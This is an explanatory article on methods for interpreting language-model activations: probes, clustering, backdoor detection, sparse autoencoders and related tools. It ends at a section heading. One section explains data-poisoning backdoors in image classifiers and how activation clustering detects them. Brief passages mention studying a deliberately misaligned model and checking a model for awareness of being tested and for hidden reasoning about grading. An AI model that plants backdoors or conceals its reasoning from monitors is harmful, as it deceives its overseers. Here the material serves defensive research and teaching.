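# Using AI models to interpret other models, and finding structure in activations without labels

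## Activations, and the ways of reading them

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A language model such as GPT-3 or Claude computes each word it produces from the input text by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers, called activations. Anyone who runs the model can print these numbers, but people can't interpret a list of several thousand decimals just by looking at it. Researchers have built two broad families of tools for interpreting activations. One looks for structure in the activations themselves, by grouping similar ones or splitting each into a sum of simpler parts, and doesn't need anyone to label them first. The other uses a second language model, called a *reader model*, to describe in words what the activations contain. The model whose activations people want to interpret is called the *subject model*.

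### One sentence inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Given the text "The capital of France is", a transformer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (here five), and looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each. From then on, each token has its own running vector, called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and at any point it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

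A *layer* is one processing step that takes its input from the stream and adds its result back. Two kinds alternate. Attention layers carry information from one token to another: at the start, the stream at "is" holds nothing about France, so an attention layer has to copy something over from "France" and "capital" before the model can produce the right city. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron; "feed-forward layer" means the same) then work on each token separately. If x is the stream at one token, the two steps are

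x ← x + attention(x, earlier tokens)

x ← x + W₂ · f(W₁ · x)

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights and f is a simple nonlinear function. A common choice for f is the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of f(W₁ · x) is a *neuron*. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, use this definition and say that a neuron fires when its value is positive. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so a stream of 1,000 numbers goes with about 4,000 neurons in every such layer. After the last layer the model turns the stream at "is" into a score for each token it could print next, and "Paris" ought to come out on top.

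An *activation*, or activation vector, is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer for one token. It can be the residual stream after that layer or the values of the layer's neurons. A five-token sentence gives 250 residual-stream vectors in a model with 50 layers.

One way to read activations that takes little compute is the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step after every layer instead of only the last. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) does this with GPT-2 medium on a capital-city example and finds distinct stages. The earlier layers prepare the argument (the country), later ones turn the country into its capital, and after that the top prediction stops changing. The logit lens can express an activation only as a weighted list of tokens, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues point out in *Natural Language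 Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

### Why single neurons proved hard to read

There is little reason to expect each number in the residual stream to stand for something on its own. If one rotated the whole stream and adjusted the weights that read from and write to it accordingly, the model would behave identically with entirely different coordinates. Neurons are more promising to interpret one at a time, because the function f acts on each of them separately, so there is some reason to expect training to line up meaningful properties with single neurons.

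In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1 and found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle. Another neuron, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They looked for a subtle visual property shared by all three and found none. The neuron detects whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called *polysemantic*, and they also make the connections between neurons harder to analyze. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relations.

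Language models seem to be worse in this respect. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) analyzed a small one-layer model in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers still work on the problem at the level of neurons. For example, *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several cooperating language models to separate the different patterns that activate a single neuron.

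The best-known explanation is *superposition*. It starts from the idea of a *feature*, a direction in activation space that someone proposes as a unit of meaning. A direction here is a fixed pattern across all the coordinates, and an activation is then a weighted sum of such patterns, with the weights saying how strongly each feature is present:

h ≈ x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use this extra room to store more features than they have neurons, which causes some interference between the features. The interference is tolerable if features are sparse, meaning that any given text involves only a few of them.

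*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out in full the smallest possible case of superposition, in which a network stores two features in one number. Let the features be "is written in French" and "mentions a dog", each either 0 or 1, and let the network store only their difference, h = French − dog. A value of +1 then means French and −1 means dog. A value of 0 usually means neither, but a French text that mentions a dog also gives 0, so h cannot distinguish the two. If each feature appears independently with probability p, both appear together with probability p². A decoder that reads positive values as French and negative values as dog recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 99 per cent at p = 0.01. A linear decoder, which can only multiply h by a constant and add another, recovers at most half, however rare the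 features are.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that training can produce arrangements of this kind on its own. They trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were almost always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as the points of a pentagon.

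This shows that superposition can happen, but not how much of the polysemanticity in a large language model it explains. Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Polysemantic neurons may also have other causes. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which superposition was impossible and still got polysemantic neurons. In their example, a model has a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, three tokens remain possible whenever it is off, and the average loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two of the four, two tokens are always possible, and the loss drops to about 0.7. Ordinary training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron. Neurons can also look polysemantic when features are at right angles to one another but don't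 line up with individual neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model.

A direction may also not always be the right unit. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes recent work in which some meaningful features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. Still, the hypothesis has guided much of the field's research. If it is even roughly right, the things worth finding are directions, which outnumber the neurons, and researchers have no list of them.

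### Supervised and unsupervised methods

An investigator can start with a guess about what the activations represent or let the data suggest one. *Supervised* methods learn from examples whose answers are already known, while *unsupervised* methods learn from the activations alone.

The standard supervised tool is the *linear probe*, a linear classifier trained on activations to detect one property chosen in advance. It computes w · h + b, a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant, and classifies the property as present when the result exceeds a threshold. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains the idea with an imaginary network of three neurons. A researcher feeds it cat-related text in many contexts, averages the activations to get [0.8, 0, 0.35], and then treats closeness to that direction as a sign of cats. The probe depends on its examples. If the network has one direction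 for cats as pets and another for cats in biology, a probe built only from sentences about pets may miss text about cats in biology.

Probe scores are also easy to over-read. In the French-and-dog example, a linear probe does badly although almost all the information is there, so a low score does not show that a feature is absent. A high score does not show that the network uses the feature, either. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Hänni and colleagues on networks with suitable random weights, which have learned nothing. A linear readout can still recover from these networks, with small error, whether any two given input properties are both present.

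Unsupervised methods don't require researchers to guess the property first, so they could in principle find something nobody thought to look for. But their output is unlabeled. An algorithm may group 300 activations together or find a recurring direction, and somebody still has to work out what the group or direction means.

Methods that use one model to read another differ in how much they learn from known answers. Activation oracles are language models that take activations as input and answer questions about them. They learn from questions whose answers the researchers already know from the source text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns mainly by turning an activation into text and the text back into the activation, which requires no known answers, although its training starts from summaries that another model wrote. Both methods produce fluent English, so one can't infer from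 fluency whether a method learned from known answers.

### How to check an explanation

Several of the unsupervised methods rebuild the activation from their own description of it, and researchers score the result by the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the true activation, ĥ the reconstruction, h̄ the mean of all activations, and ‖ ‖² squared distance. The numerator is the reconstruction error, and the denominator is the variance, which is the error from guessing the mean every time. FVE is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for guessing the mean, and negative for a method that does worse than that. If the reconstruction error is three tenths of the variance, FVE is 0.7.

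FVE measures how much of the activation the reconstruction preserves, but not whether the description is true or even intelligible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that nothing in their reconstruction objective forces the intermediate text to relate to what the activation is about. FVE also weights all variance equally, so a reconstruction could lose a small component that determines the model's answer and still score almost as well. Assessing the content of an explanation requires other checks, and three recur in this literature.

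The *prediction test* checks whether an explanation predicts activations on new text. If a neuron responds to legal clauses, it should activate on new legal clauses but not on recipes. Feldhus and Kopf describe the usual automated version, in which a language model receives only the written description and a new passage, then predicts the neuron's value at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Feldhus and Kopf caution that a high score may partly reflect the language model's own skill at spotting patterns.

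Passing this test shows what sets a feature off. The *intervention test* asks whether changing the activation changes the model's behaviour as the explanation implies. The usual way to do it is *steering*, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs:

h → h + α‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The vector v gives the direction of the push, and α gives its size relative to the activation's own length. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this form on Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Their NLA's explanation of the activation at the line break suggested that the model already represented a plan to end the second line on "rabbit". They rewrote that explanation to be about a mouse, a house and cheese, converted both versions back into activations, and steered with the difference at the line break only. With a strong enough push, "mouse"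 and "house" became the most common endings, which is decent evidence that the direction has something to do with the rhyme. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were garbled. Failed interventions like these are hard to interpret because they have several possible reasons, including that the plan may sit mainly at another layer or be spread over several tokens.

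Bricken and colleagues say that the same interpretation of a feature should explain both when it is active and how it affects later layers. They add that the features together should account for a good part of what the layer does.

An explanation can meet all of these demands and still be useless. The *usefulness test* is whether it helps someone complete a task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for instance, gave an automated investigator a model that had been deliberately misaligned for an earlier study, and compared how well the investigator found the root cause with and without their tool. The comparison matters more than the raw success rate, since a capable investigator may find the cause just by talking to the model.

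### The positions

Three of the six approaches to reading activations are grouping, splitting, and labeling. In grouping, an algorithm clusters similar activations or neurons, and each cluster is a candidate concept. Bricken and colleagues split activations using sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features out of many. In labeling, a language model reads the texts that activate a neuron or feature and writes a short description of what they have in common.

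Activation oracles are meant to let an investigator question the activation directly, because an investigator usually has a particular question in mind. An NLA is meant to describe the activation in text, which can bring up things the investigator did not know to ask about. Other researchers prefer simpler tools, chiefly linear probes, and want to see the elaborate methods beat them before relying on anything else. Feldhus and Kopf cite supporting work from 2025 by Smith and colleagues, in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes.

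Few researchers work on only one of these methods. Joshua Batson of Anthropic, for example, co-wrote both the 2023 sparse autoencoder paper and the 2026 NLA paper. The methods are also easy to combine. A language model can label the features that a sparse autoencoder finds, and researchers can steer a model with a direction from any source. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a linear probe to estimate how often the model's activations represented being in a test, according to Astral Codex Ten. It also used an NLA to look for reasoning about grading that didn't appear in the model's output.

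## The case for grouping similar activations

In clustering, the simplest unsupervised method, an algorithm groups similar activations and a researcher reads the texts or images behind each group. The argument for it is that a network's later layers receive an input only as the activations that earlier layers computed. Two inputs with identical activations therefore get the same output, and two with very similar activations usually get similar ones. If a network has learned to process contracts one way and recipes another, contracts should lie close to other contracts in activation space. The groups would then show which kinds of input the network processes differently.

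Two inputs can produce the same output even when their activations are far apart, because a network may have several ways of arriving at that output. Clustering activations can therefore be useful, since it may separate inputs that their outputs alone would not distinguish.

### Grouping inputs and grouping neurons

Suppose a researcher records the values of three neurons on four tokens and writes them in a table, X, with a row for each token and a column for each neuron. The numbers here are invented:

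| Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| verdict | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| lawsuit | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| fromage | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| bonjour | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Clustering the rows groups tokens that produce similar activations, which here gives a legal pair and a French pair. Clustering the columns groups neurons that fire on the same tokens. It finds very little in this table because neurons 1 and 2 never fire together, and neuron 3 fires weakly with each of them once. Row clusters are sets of inputs, useful for finding which texts a model processes similarly, while column clusters are parts of the network that someone could switch off or amplify.

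People often confuse the two operations, and the wording of papers can add to the confusion. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) write that they cluster the "hidden nodes" of BERT, an early transformer language model from Google. But the vectors they group represent words in context, so they are clustering rows.

### Three algorithms for one problem

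K-means, hierarchical clustering and non-negative matrix factorization look like different techniques, but all three approximate the table X by a product of two smaller tables:

X ≈ Z · D

D is a dictionary whose k rows are each a pattern across the neurons. Z holds the codes, one row per token, which give the amount of each pattern in that token's activation. The algorithms are all designed to keep the squared difference between X and Z · D small, and they differ mainly in which codes they allow.

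K-means restricts Z the most. Each row contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so each activation is replaced with one pattern, the centre of its cluster. The researcher picks the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm starts from k provisional centres. It assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned activations, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. With k = 2, the table above gives the centres (4.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 3.5, 0.5). Each token's squared distance from its centre is 0.5, for a total of 2. The squared distances from the overall mean, (2.25, 1.75, 0.5), add up to 34.5. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is therefore 1 − 2/34.5, or about 0.94.

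That is a high score from two patterns, but four clusters would score a perfect 1 by giving every token its own centre. FVE alone therefore can't determine the right number of clusters. K-means can also produce different clusters from different starting centres, so researchers usually run it several times.

*Hierarchical clustering* starts with every activation in its own cluster and repeatedly merges pairs of clusters. A common rule, Ward's criterion, picks the merger that adds least to the total squared error. In the example, joining the two legal tokens adds 1, joining the two French tokens adds 1, and joining the resulting pairs adds 32.5. This jump is a good reason to stop at two clusters. The mergers form a tree, which can show small groups inside larger ones. Cutting the tree at any height again gives codes with a single 1 per row. However, the algorithm never undoes a merger, and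 the usual versions need the distance between every pair of activations.

*Non-negative matrix factorization* allows any codes Z that are zero or positive, and requires the same of the dictionary D. Each activation becomes a sum of patterns that can't cancel one another. The algorithm alternates between improving Z with D fixed and improving D with Z fixed. A semi-nonnegative version drops the restriction on D, which suits neurons that can take negative values. Factorization also groups both rows and columns, since the codes show which tokens share a pattern and the pattern shows which neurons are active together.

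The difference matters once a token belongs to two groups. Suppose the text also contains "juge", the French word for judge, with the activation (4, 3, 1). If the two centres stay fixed, the nearest one is the legal centre, at a squared distance of 9.5. That is almost five times the error on the other four tokens combined. K-means would put "juge" among the legal words and lose the fact that it is French, whereas a method that can add the two patterns gets the error below 0.02. Legal French could have its own cluster, but covering 20 subjects in 10 languages this way takes 200 clusters, compared with 30 patterns if the method can add them. The case for clustering therefore gets weaker the more activations combine patterns instead of falling into separate groups.

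### Finding poisoned training data

One of the clearest successes of clustering comes from computer security. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who adds pictures of stop signs with a sticker on them to an image classifier's training data and labels them as speed limits. The trained network works normally until it receives a picture of a stop sign with such a sticker. The defender has the training data but doesn't know what the trigger looks like, or whether there is one.

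Their method trains the network on the suspect data and records the activations of the last hidden layer. For each label, it then reduces the examples' activations to 10 dimensions and splits them into two clusters with k-means. The reasoning is that the network uses different features to give a real speed limit sign and a doctored stop sign the same label, so their activations should differ. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 10 per cent of each class poisoned, the two clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97 per cent accuracy.

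Chen and colleagues also ran the same procedure on the raw pixels, where accuracy fell to 58.6 per cent, though it reached 90.8 per cent when a third of the data was poisoned. This control indicates that the network's processing made the groups easy to find and that they weren't already there in the images. In another experiment they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. The two clusters separated the poisoned images from the legitimate ones with 99.9 per cent accuracy, rather than following the differences between the real digits. Chen and colleagues suggest that training never required the network to tell 7s, 8s and 9s apart, since all three had the same label, but did require it to distinguish them from the other digits. If that's right, the clusters tracked the distinctions the network had learned, as the argument for clustering implies.

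K-means with k = 2 returns two clusters whether or not the data has been poisoned, so the defender still has to decide if either one is suspicious. The most reliable check was to retrain the network without one cluster and see how the new network classified the removed examples. In nine of the ten poisoned classes examined, it assigned at least 90 per cent of them to the class they had come from. Checks that took less computation were less reliable. One compared the sizes of the clusters, since poison should form the smaller one, but some clean digit classes split 70/30, about the same as a class of warning signs with 30 per cent poison. The silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are, was 0.09 for the warning signs both with and without poison.

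Later work found harder cases. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and clean examples don't separate well in feature space when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), clean image sets and sets containing backdoored images had overlapping silhouette scores, and many clean sets scored among the highest. That test used backdoors found in ordinary networks, so it doesn't contradict the 2018 results on deliberately poisoned ones, but it suggests that the method works only if the network has learned the backdoor as something quite distinct.

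### Image atlases and concepts in BERT

Other researchers have used grouping to survey everything a layer represents, rather than to answer one question about each class as in the security application. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) did this for InceptionV1, the image classifier in which Olah and colleagues found their polysemantic neuron. The researchers took one activation from a random position in each of a million images and used the UMAP algorithm to arrange the activations on a plane, with similar ones near each other. They then drew a grid over the plane, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated a picture of what would produce that average.

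One region of the resulting map moves from animal heads to fur, then legs, then bare ground and beaches. Comparing layers is more informative. In a middle layer, sand and water have separate activations that both count towards the class "sandbar", while a later layer appears to combine them into one. The researchers also used an atlas to explain why adding a picture of a baseball to an image could change its classification from "grey whale" to "great white shark".

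The grid sets the boundaries between groups in an atlas, so an atlas isn't strictly a clustering. The researchers warn that the map contains only activations from the sampled images. They also warn that a smooth path across the flat map, such as one from a single person to a crowd, may not be smooth in the original space.

Dalvi and colleagues ran hierarchical clustering with Ward's criterion on the contextual vectors of words in each layer, and called each cluster a *latent concept*. They chose 1,000 clusters per layer because fewer would have left many clusters with more than 1,000 tokens, and more would have produced many with fewer than five different words. The number of concepts therefore depends partly on what cluster sizes are convenient to read.

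In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) used these clusters to explain individual predictions, in a method called LACOAT. The same word can fall into several clusters depending on its context, as in their example of "trump", whose clusters capture different senses of the word. They also cluster the special token that BERT-like models use to classify a whole sentence, so a prediction can be explained by the cluster its classification token belongs to. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) used a version of LACOAT with 400 clusters as a baseline. In that version, a logistic regression assigns tokens from new sentences, which weren't part of the original tree, to the existing clusters.

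### Replacing the tree with a codebook

Hierarchical clustering is hard to scale. For 200,000 tokens there are about 20 billion pairwise distances, and storing them at eight bytes each takes 160 gigabytes. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, propose a cheaper method, VQLC, based on *vector quantization*. This means replacing each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, the codebook, much as k-means replaces an activation with its nearest centre. VQLC adds a small network on either side. An encoder transforms the activation h into a vector e, the codebook supplies the entry c closest to e, and a decoder turns c into a reconstruction ĥ. Training minimizes

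‖h − ĥ‖² + 0.25 · ‖e − c‖²

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps the encoder's output close to the codebook. Each of the 400 entries moves towards a running average of the vectors assigned to it. If an entry goes unused for 100 training steps, VQLC resets it to a vector that the current codebook fits badly.

Yu and colleagues compared the three methods on four models (BERT, RoBERTa, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 3B) and three text-classification tasks (film-review sentiment, toxic comments and news topics), for 12 combinations in all. To test whether a concept mattered to a prediction, they removed the concept's direction from the activation at the token used to make the prediction and measured how much the model's confidence changed. They also asked three language models to rank the concepts as explanations, on 50 examples per combination.

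| | K-means | Hierarchical (LACOAT) | VQLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run time | 7 minutes for 500,000 tokens | 3.5 hours for 100,000 | 9 minutes for 500,000 |
| Peak memory | 17.5 GB for 500,000 tokens | 229 GB for 200,000, then failed | 2.5 GB for 500,000 |
| Largest confidence change | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Best average rank from the judges | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

VQLC is clearly more practical than hierarchical clustering at this scale, but its advantage over k-means is less certain. K-means can also process data in small batches, so the memory gap may come largely from the implementation. Many of the differences in quality are small. On news topics with Qwen, for example, the confidence changes were 0.195 for VQLC, 0.196 for LACOAT and 0.203 for k-means. Starting VQLC from a random codebook raised its score to 0.226, a larger difference than any between the three methods.

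The two kinds of evaluation also gave different results. With Llama, removing the VQLC concept changed confidence the most on all three tasks, yet the judges preferred another method's concepts on all three. A direction can matter to a prediction even when the words in its cluster don't explain that prediction well. This may be partly because a cluster centre also contains whatever the clusters share. In the four-token example, both centres have 0.5 in the third coordinate, so removing either direction also removes some of what the two groups share.

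Yu and colleagues also compared VQLC with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They assigned each token only to its most active feature, then used the average activation of each feature's tokens as a concept. On film reviews with a Qwen model, this changed confidence by 0.058, against 0.296 for VQLC. This is a rather unfavourable way to use an SAE, because an SAE describes each activation with several features at once. When they switched off the five most active features directly, the SAE did slightly better than VQLC on toxic comments (0.327 against 0.304) but still much worse on film reviews. Yu and colleagues present the SAE as a complementary comparison, not a baseline.

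### Groups of neurons

Clusters of tokens do not show which parts of the network produce the grouping. To find these parts, *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applies semi-nonnegative factorization to the neurons of MLP layers in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the larger models, the paper keeps only the largest 1 per cent of entries in each pattern, so each pattern is a small group of neurons that tend to be active together. The codes from the factorization show which tokens gave rise to the group. Multiplying the pattern by the layer's output weights, W₂, gives the direction that the group adds to the residual stream.

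They evaluated the groups in two ways. For the prediction test, a language model described each group from the tokens with the largest codes, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five that didn't. In most layers, over three quarters of the groups matched the fitting sentences better. For the intervention test, they amplified each group while the model continued the words "I think that", and another model graded the text for fluency and for how strongly it expressed the concept. The neuron groups scored higher than publicly available SAEs at every layer tested, and often matched or exceeded *difference-in-means*, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral text from the average on text about the concept. Steering was still weak in absolute terms. The combined score in Llama, on a scale from 0 to 2, averaged 0.10 at the first layer and 0.45 at the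 best of the five layers reported.

In GPT-2 Large, the groups of neurons for the seven days of the week all shared a core set of neurons. Amplifying this core raised the model's next-token scores for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to Monday raised the score for "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered the other six. Amplifying Thursday's neurons also slightly raised the score for "Wednesday", but the overall pattern is decent evidence that the model builds specific concepts by adding to more general ones. Plain clustering would miss this because it puts each neuron in only one group.

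The main weakness is scale. The factorizations in the main comparison came from 200 sentences that GPT-4o-mini had written about 20 chosen concepts, and none had more than 500 patterns. Shafran and colleagues also trained SAEs on the same 200 sentences for a matched comparison, but acknowledge that so little data made the training unstable. It remains unclear whether the method works as well on ordinary text with thousands of patterns. K-means was still useful for initializing the factorization, where it gave similar scores and cut the average number of iterations from about 3,300 to 1,500.

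### Regions instead of centres

Ordinary k-means keeps nothing about an activation except its cluster. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, keep the clusters but also describe the variation inside each one. They use a *mixture of factor analyzers*, a statistical model from the 1990s, in which an activation in region k is

h ≈ μₖ + Wₖ · z

Here μₖ is the centre of the region, Wₖ contains ten directions in which activations there tend to vary, and z measures how far this activation lies along each of them. K-means on 4 million activations supplies the initial centres, and training on 100 million then adjusts the centres and directions together. Each layer studied in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B is divided into up to 32,000 regions.

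Some regions were narrow, such as one for the token "National", where one direction leads towards sports leagues and another towards committees and Congress. Others were broad, such as one covering film and fiction genres. Gemma's regions became mostly narrow as their number grew, while Llama's stayed mostly broad, so the two models seem to organize their activations differently. Concepts also spread over several regions, so a single region is often too small to count as a whole concept. When a language model compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours, 61 per cent shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20 per cent with all three.

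The additional directions only partly solve the problem of "juge", because a region's directions are learned from how its own members vary. In the four-token example, the legal tokens differ only in neurons 1 and 3, so a direction learned from them would lower the squared error on "juge" from 9.5 to 9 at best. The region could represent being French only if that were a common kind of variation among legal tokens.

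In steering tests, moving an activation towards a region's centre worked better than adding an SAE feature in most settings. It roughly doubled the median score on Gemma and raised it by about a third on Llama, though one of the two Llama layers was an exception. Putting the concept in the prompt worked better than any of the unsupervised methods. The researchers also report that 96 per cent of their decomposition was interpretable on average, against 29 per cent for SAEs. These figures are hard to compare because human annotators judged whether an activation's position within its region made sense, while a language model checked the SAE features against existing descriptions. A region's decomposition also has only two parts to interpret.

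One benchmark tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that carries a particular variable, such as a city's continent, so that changing this part changes the model's answer accordingly. Shafran and colleagues found regions in unlabeled data, then used labeled examples to select which regions and directions to use. On Gemma, their method scored 85.7 per cent for continents, compared with 71.7 for SAEs and 84.2 for the leading supervised method. For the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, it scored 80.2, compared with 64.9 for SAEs and 92.0 for the leading supervised method. When they used only the regions' centres, the continent score stayed at 86 per cent, so knowing the region was enough for that variable, but the multiple-choice score dropped from 80 to 39.

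## The case for splitting activations into sparse features

"Juge" is hard to cluster because its activation is partly legal and partly French. Supporters of sparse features think nearly every activation in a language model is like this. A word can be French, part of a legal argument, the third item in a list and sarcastic at once, so supporters expect its activation to be a sum of a few meanings from a very large stock. Sorting the activation into one group would lose most of those meanings. Anthropic's interpretability team has done much of the work on this idea, and groups at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the non-profit EleutherAI have also worked on it.

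The activation of "juge" was (4, 3, 1). Suppose there is one feature for legal text, (1, 0, 0), and one for French, (0, 1, 0). With weights of 4 and 3, they add up to (4, 3, 0), which leaves a squared error of 1, compared with 9.5 for the nearest cluster centre. Non-negative matrix factorization can also add patterns together, but supporters of sparse features want a much longer list of patterns, enough to cover everything the model represents. If the superposition hypothesis is right, that list has to contain more features than the activation has numbers.

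### How a sparse autoencoder works

The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with two layers that researchers train on activations from the subject model. The first layer, the *encoder*, computes how strongly each feature is present:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (h − b) + cᵢ)

Here h is the activation, b is a learned vector that the SAE subtracts from every activation, eᵢ holds the encoder's weights for feature i, and cᵢ is a constant that can act as a threshold. Because of the ReLU, a feature is either absent or present to some positive degree. The second layer, the *decoder*, rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions, dᵢ, each of length 1:

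ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts all these weights to minimize the following, averaged over a large number of activations:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty, with λ setting its strength. The penalty is necessary because, with more features than coordinates, you can write the same activation as a sum of features in infinitely many ways. In the French-and-dog example, where h = French − dog, h = 1 could mean French = 1 and dog = 0, or French = 3 and dog = 2. Both reconstruct h perfectly, but the first has a penalty of λ and the second 5λ, so training favors the first.

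There is no known fast algorithm for finding the sparsest possible sum in general, and the encoder only approximates it in a single step. Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger methods before choosing the SAE, partly because an SAE can learn from billions of activations and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself can't read. An SAE's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so the network's own layers can probably extract whatever the encoder can.

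The penalty also causes *shrinkage*, where the SAE underestimates every active feature. With λ = 1, the weights 4 and 3 for "juge" give an error of 1 and a penalty of 7, for a total of 8. Lowering them to 3.5 and 2.5 raises the error to 1.5 but cuts the penalty to 6, so the total improves to 7.5.

A variant called *TopK* avoids this by dropping the penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest feature values for each activation and sets the rest to zero, and training minimizes only the reconstruction error. With one feature per neuron and k = 2, "juge" keeps its 4 and 3 unchanged and loses only the 1. The researcher also sets the number of active features directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. But every token gets the same number of features, whether it is a comma or the key word in a proof. The idea is older than its use on language models, but Gao and colleagues at OpenAI popularized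 it in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), where they trained a TopK SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations.

Both versions can produce *dead features*, which stop responding to any input during training and waste part of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues resampled them. At four points in training, they found features that hadn't fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They gave each one a new direction, copied from an activation that the SAE was reconstructing badly, and a weak encoder so that it wouldn't disrupt the others. This left 168 of the 4,096 features in their main SAE dead. Another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million and behaved oddly in other ways. The researchers excluded both groups from further analysis.

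### Testing the features of a small model

In their 2023 study, Bricken and colleagues used a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, about the simplest language model in which the problem arises. They recorded 8 billion activations of these neurons and trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features. They mostly analyzed the SAE with 4,096 features.

Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. He interpreted each one and scored the interpretation out of 14, based on how confident and specific it was and how well it matched both the tokens that activated the feature or neuron and the tokens it made more likely. He saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because a polysemantic neuron can seem to have one meaning in the texts that activate it most. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning that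 he couldn't form a hypothesis for a typical neuron. The difference is large, but it rests on one rater and 162 features and neurons in total. Features also scored higher than neurons in tests where a language model wrote the descriptions.

One feature responds mostly to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98 per cent of those on which it is strongly active. Arabic's share drops to 25 per cent when the feature is barely active. The feature also misses some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature fires instead. No single neuron is equivalent to the feature. The neuron that best matches it responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and the feature's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons.

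Removing the feature from the activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When Bricken and colleagues gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value, the model continued in Arabic script instead of counting. These interventions are stronger evidence than the ratings in one respect, because nothing in an SAE's training would make a feature's effects agree with its interpretation. The SAE learns only from activations, without information about how the rest of the network uses them.

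They also replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstructions and ran the rest of the model. The reconstructions kept 79 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides, and the largest SAE's kept 94.5 per cent. The missing 21 per cent may well contain rarer features, which are the hardest to find. Some of the 79 per cent also comes from features that nobody could interpret.

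At about the same time, Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on a six-layer model and also found features more interpretable than neurons. In a comment published with the paper by Bricken and colleagues, Neel Nanda reported that its main results held up in a different one-layer model. But more than half of the features in his SAE fired very rarely, and almost all of these had nearly the same encoder weights. He couldn't work out what they represented.

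### Scaling to production models

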